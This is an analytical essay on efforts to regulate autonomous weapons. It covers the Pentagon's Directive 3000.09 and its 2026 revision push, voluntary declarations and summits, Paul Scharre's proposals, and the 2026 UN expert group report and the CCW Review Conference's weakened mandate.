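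The 2023 version of the directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, as long as they target equipment and not people, Breaking Defense reported. Scharre made the same distinction when he proposed a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons, but in the directive it only determines which weapons get extra scrutiny.

The Trump administration set out to change the policy in 2026. On 27 February the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took this as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. On 5 June a presidential memorandum required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. Its stated aim, quoted in Just Security's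 *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI" in intelligence and warfare.

A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a rapid rewrite if the new version shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee had just finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. An administration can rewrite its own directive and only has to notify Congress within 30 days, so putting the phrase into law would make it harder to remove, though no less flexible.

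On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the command was due to reach initial operation by 1 October 2027. Despite its name, its mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, which need not choose their own targets. But a military with that many drones will need many pilots unless it automates more of their work.

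### Declarations and summits

Voluntary rules seemed the easiest part of Scharre's 2018 argument to put into practice, because they need neither a treaty nor the consent of every state negotiating in Geneva. In November 2023 the United States issued the legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 40 countries joined that year. The declaration asks them to check that military AI is lawful, train the people who use it, test it properly and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

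By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. The Congressional Research Service still gave the figure of 58 in March 2026. Scharre approved of the declaration's principles but complained that it did not meaningfully restrict the uses he considered most dangerous, such as antipersonnel weapons and autonomy in nuclear operations.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. China and the United States did not sign, even though the declaration, like the two earlier texts,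 was voluntary.

### Rules of the road

Scharre's "rules of the road" were more specific than general principles of responsible use. They would govern what happens when one country's drone or robotic ship meets another's. In the 2024 essay he called for an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that reduced unplanned clashes between their navies.

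He gave two examples of what could go wrong. Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in 2019, and in March 2023 a Russian fighter jet interfered with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, causing it to crash. People were controlling both drones remotely and decided how to respond, but an autonomous drone might have fired back.

Such rules would also avoid part of the verification problem. Scharre and Lamberth suggested in 2022 that states could agree on how an autonomous ship behaves near other vessels, or on how an armed one signals that it is about to use force. Other countries could see whether a ship followed the rules without inspecting its software. They admitted that a state could quickly change a ship's behaviour with a software update, which would undermine trust.

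Military powers have endorsed broad statements about testing and responsibility, but they have not agreed, in the declaration or at the summits, on rules for how their robots should behave when encountering each other. In late 2025, Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries still needed to agree on such rules.

The closest thing to a success was an agreement on nuclear weapons. In the early 2020s Scharre complained that China and Russia had not publicly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, which he considered a very low bar. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not joined them. The agreement was possible partly because neither government wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war.

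### How Scharre's views changed

Scharre has not changed his mind about a full ban. In 2024 he called attempts to ban autonomous weapons entirely "likely futile", because "their military value is simply too great". In the same essay, he also wrote that their military value was still unknown, and that governments were reluctant to give up something that might prove valuable. The second explanation is more cautious and fits the evidence better, though either would lead a government to refuse a ban.

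He has become much more willing to recommend alternatives. In *Army of None*, he set out a range of options without plainly choosing among them. He urged states in his 2024 essay to consider five measures and warned that the time to regulate was running out. The measures included a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons, an agreement on autonomous incidents, sharing of good practice in testing military AI, and a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons.

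The remaining measure was a more precise version of his principle of human involvement. Before authorising an attack, a person would need enough information about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack was lawful. States could also limit the area, duration and targets of any autonomous attack. This resembles the conditions in the GGE's rolling text. Scharre was willing to see states adopt the principle as binding law, through either the CCW or the General Assembly, though he acknowledged that the principle would legitimise autonomous weapons that followed the rules.

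His paper with Lamberth had gone further than the book on verification. They argued that inspectors would be of limited use because a state could install forbidden software as soon as the inspectors left. They suggested limiting features that outsiders can see, such as a weapon's size or range. If states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, for example, they could prohibit all small armed drones, however simple their software. The idea resembles the weight limit discussed in Boston in 2019, but it would require armies to give up the piloted drones that both sides in Ukraine now rely on. Scharre did not include it among the five measures he proposed in 2024.

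By late 2025 Scharre was also arguing that some commitments do not need verification. If the United States would keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did, it would lose nothing by asking them to promise the same. This reasoning does not extend to autonomous weapons in general. Scharre expected strong competitive pressure to remove humans from some decisions in war, and said he did not know how anyone could limit the speed of warfare in practice.

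## 2026: the agreed text and the failed attempt to start treaty negotiations

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a report setting out the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The group had met for 30 days over three years. It works by consensus, so the text needed the agreement of Russia and the United States. Supporters of a treaty hoped the CCW's Review Conference in November would approve negotiations based on the text. Russia refused, and the conference extended the GGE's work to 2028 instead.

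### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The report's definition covers weapons and other technology that, "operating together", can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by an operator. The legal scholar Aurel Sari analysed this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record how delegates had understood the definition. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, he said it depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. The Harpy would therefore seem to fall under the definition even though its makers designed it to destroy radars, because its warhead can also kill the people operating them.

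In den Bosch also explained that a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out an attack have chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but is covered if they have only named a category and the weapon selects which members of it to attack. A salvo of missiles fired at a tank column chosen by a commander would probably be excluded, while a drone sent to look for any tank in a valley would be covered. Scharre draws a similar line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

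The phrase "operating together" is vaguer than the requirement in earlier drafts that the components be "functionally integrated". The earlier wording would have left out, for example, a weather station whose data a missile battery can use but doesn't need. In den Bosch thought the new phrase meant the same thing. Sari doubts it, because in a modern network any of several sensors might find the target and any of several computers might confirm it. He warns that states might have to treat equipment that is not a weapon as part of one, and review its legality.

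States could agree on this definition more easily because it did not yet oblige anyone to disarm. Türkiye told the meeting it regarded the definition as descriptive and "without prejudice to future understandings", so states could easily reopen the argument if they ever negotiate binding rules.

### Human judgment, and weapons that target people

In den Bosch summarised the rest of the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report affirms that the laws of war, and the prohibitions that follow from them, apply to autonomous weapons. It requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks are lawful, and describes how people can exercise them. It also lists ways to reduce risk during a weapon's development and use, and covers responsibility and accountability.

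His summary mentions no rule against targeting people, the option that Scharre had considered more feasible than a full ban.

The requirement for human judgment is close to Scharre's general principle of human involvement and more specific than the 2019 principles, but states can still read it very differently. Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new legal standards and did not require "constant direct human control" at every stage of a weapon's use. Türkiye also said that a weapon could carry out autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important and that each state should decide what form it takes. A government could accept the principle on these terms without changing any of its weapons.

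### The cuts

According to UNODA (2026), In den Bosch circulated the draft report on 7 July. The ICRC welcomed it in August in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), saying it captured much of the substance of the group's discussions. On 3 September, with a day and a half of talks left, In den Bosch issued a shorter revision.

The revision dropped the paragraph against making or transferring weapons that nobody could lawfully use. In a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to deal with transfers.

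The paragraph was narrow, but it would have applied in peacetime. Rules on use have to be followed during a war, which is when Scharre expected states to abandon them. A state that has never built a forbidden weapon would have to do more than "flip the switch" to use one.

More cuts followed on the last day. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that day, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that the United States and Russia had put agreement in doubt. On 26 September the Washington Post published an investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. 谭 (2026) summarised it for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. By this account, American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text in a closed meeting, after the UN had switched off its cameras and outside observers had left. Each country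 brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

The two countries had removed requirements that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", that states consider ethics, and that people review AI-identified military targets before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of the same investigation, also reports the removal of human review. Austria gave a similar account at the preparatory meeting, complaining that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

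Some of the deleted content survives elsewhere. The summary by In den Bosch still includes a requirement that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The most important loss was probably the requirement for human review. If a person had to check every target before a strike, the weapon would be semi-autonomous in Scharre's sense, so a strict human review requirement would have come close to banning fully autonomous weapons without using the word "ban".

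The American position is harder to explain, because the Pentagon's own directive contains similar safeguards. The Trump administration had ordered an update to the directive, due by 3 September, but no new version had appeared by late that month. American negotiators may have been reluctant to accept international safeguards when their government was about to rewrite its own.

On 3 September, Switzerland called the revised draft the "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward, and Brazil called any further dilution "untenable". A day later, both accepted a weaker text. In a consensus forum, states that want an agreement are easy to pressure because they get nothing if the talks fail, while a state that prefers no new rules loses very little. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though it did not reflect all the progress states had made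 (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

### Who wanted to negotiate

By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Of these, 66 were CCW parties, up from 42 the previous November and just over half of the convention's membership. As with the 2025 statement, being ready to negotiate did not commit a state to any particular prohibition.

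In October the General Assembly's First Committee voted on autonomous weapons again, reportedly with 163 states in favour, seven more than in 2025. That put some political pressure on the Geneva conference, but the Assembly cannot set the GGE's mandate.

Governments were further apart at the September preparatory meeting than one would expect from these numbers. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and argued that more discussion would not settle anything. Russia still saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". Britain hoped for a new mandate that built on the report and kept the consensus behind it, but did not ask for treaty negotiations.

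China said it expected the conference to reach a mandate "through consensus-based negotiations", referring to negotiations over the mandate itself. It supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW but did not say whether rules on autonomous weapons should be binding.

France and Germany had signed the 2025 statement of readiness to negotiate. At the September session, France said the text was not a treaty but thought the group had the core of what it would need later. Türkiye openly opposed using the GGE's work as a step towards binding rules, so Russia and the United States were not the only obstacles.

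### The Review Conference

When the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, states had proposed several timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee responsible for autonomous weapons, proposed two years. The United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement.

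Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers, the organisations and non-member states that attend without a say in decisions. It had used procedure in a similar way in 2024. This time the delay used up part of a conference scheduled for only five days.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he clearly sympathizes with that goal. He reports that a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. The wording then changed as follows.

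| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" suggested in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that states would presume to be a protocol, then the same instrument without that presumption |
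| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority made its biggest legal concession before the last two steps, when it accepted "instrument" in place of "protocol", which left the legal status open. So by 2 a.m. it had given up its demand for a treaty and was asking only that the negotiations produce some prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions" and "restrictions" as well as to "negotiate". Without prohibitions and restrictions, the mandate no longer required the result to forbid anything, and it no longer included the two-tier approach.

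Russia's head of delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions permitting negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected that this was a tactic. A negotiator bound by instructions from home can demand concessions without having to defend the position. The claim may also have been true.

Other reports support the outline of Løvold's account. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, describes an all-night session that ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November without overcoming Russian objections. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also attributes the failure to Russia.

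The evidence about the United States is less specific. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline and describes both as weakening the text during the week, but the objections he reports from the last hours came from Russia. The American proposal shows that the United States did not want a treaty, but not whether it would have blocked the 2 a.m. wording if Russia had accepted it.

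### The new mandate

The GGE has two more years to develop an instrument by consensus. It is due to meet in March 2027 and again in August and September. The conference did not decide whether the instrument should be legally binding, and the GGE is to make a recommendation on this, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

This goes somewhat further than the 2023 mandate, which required the group to formulate only "elements" of an instrument. The two-year limit is much shorter than the five years the United States had proposed. But a determined government will have at least two more chances to stop a treaty, first when the GGE tries to agree on its text and recommendation, and then when the CCW's parties decide whether to adopt the result as a protocol.

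Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She also acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026, but he will leave office at the end of the year before negotiations have started.

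Campaigners considered the conference a failure. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark, the physicist and AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talks about the weapons. Brazil had wanted a protocol within a year, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

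Nakamitsu has a reasonable case if the outcome is compared with a complete breakdown, which was possible when Russia was still blocking the agenda on Monday. The states kept a forum that includes the main military powers and gave it a task with an end date. The campaigners compare the outcome with what most governments at the conference had asked for, almost none of which was in the agreed text. They are more convincing on the question of a treaty, because Russia has no reason under the new mandate to change its position before 2028.

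### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold quotes Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, who thought the outcome called into question "the viability of the current negotiating framework". He concludes that states serious about legal rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. The obvious alternatives are for the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote, or for a group of willing states to negotiate by themselves, as the supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s.

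The states that made up the large majorities in New York would not necessarily join either effort. India voted for the 2025 resolution but insisted that the CCW was the right forum. The seven states that led the push in November also asked for a protocol inside the CCW, and Austria, the most persistent sponsor in New York, told the September meeting that responsibility lay with all the convention's parties. To join either effort, these states would have to change their strategy as well as their venue.

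The new mandate could make that change harder. A hesitant government can now say it is waiting for the GGE to finish in 2028, and that a parallel process would undermine it. The United States made that objection in 2023, and Russia repeated in September that discussing the weapons in other forums would be "counterproductive". If supporters wait, these governments would have two years to build and sell more of the weapons, with no assurance of a better result.

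Negotiators outside the CCW could restore the provisions that the GGE lost. They could prohibit making and transferring certain weapons, require people to review targets, and adopt the ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the Red Cross has wanted since 2021. No single government could remove these provisions on the last night of talks. If enough countries that make these weapons joined, the treaty might also make some weapons harder to buy for states that never signed it.

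But a member that expected to fight Russia would have to give up weapons that Russia could keep if it stayed outside the treaty. Such a treaty would be easiest to sign for governments that feel safe and hardest for those most likely to use autonomous weapons soon, including Ukraine and its neighbours.
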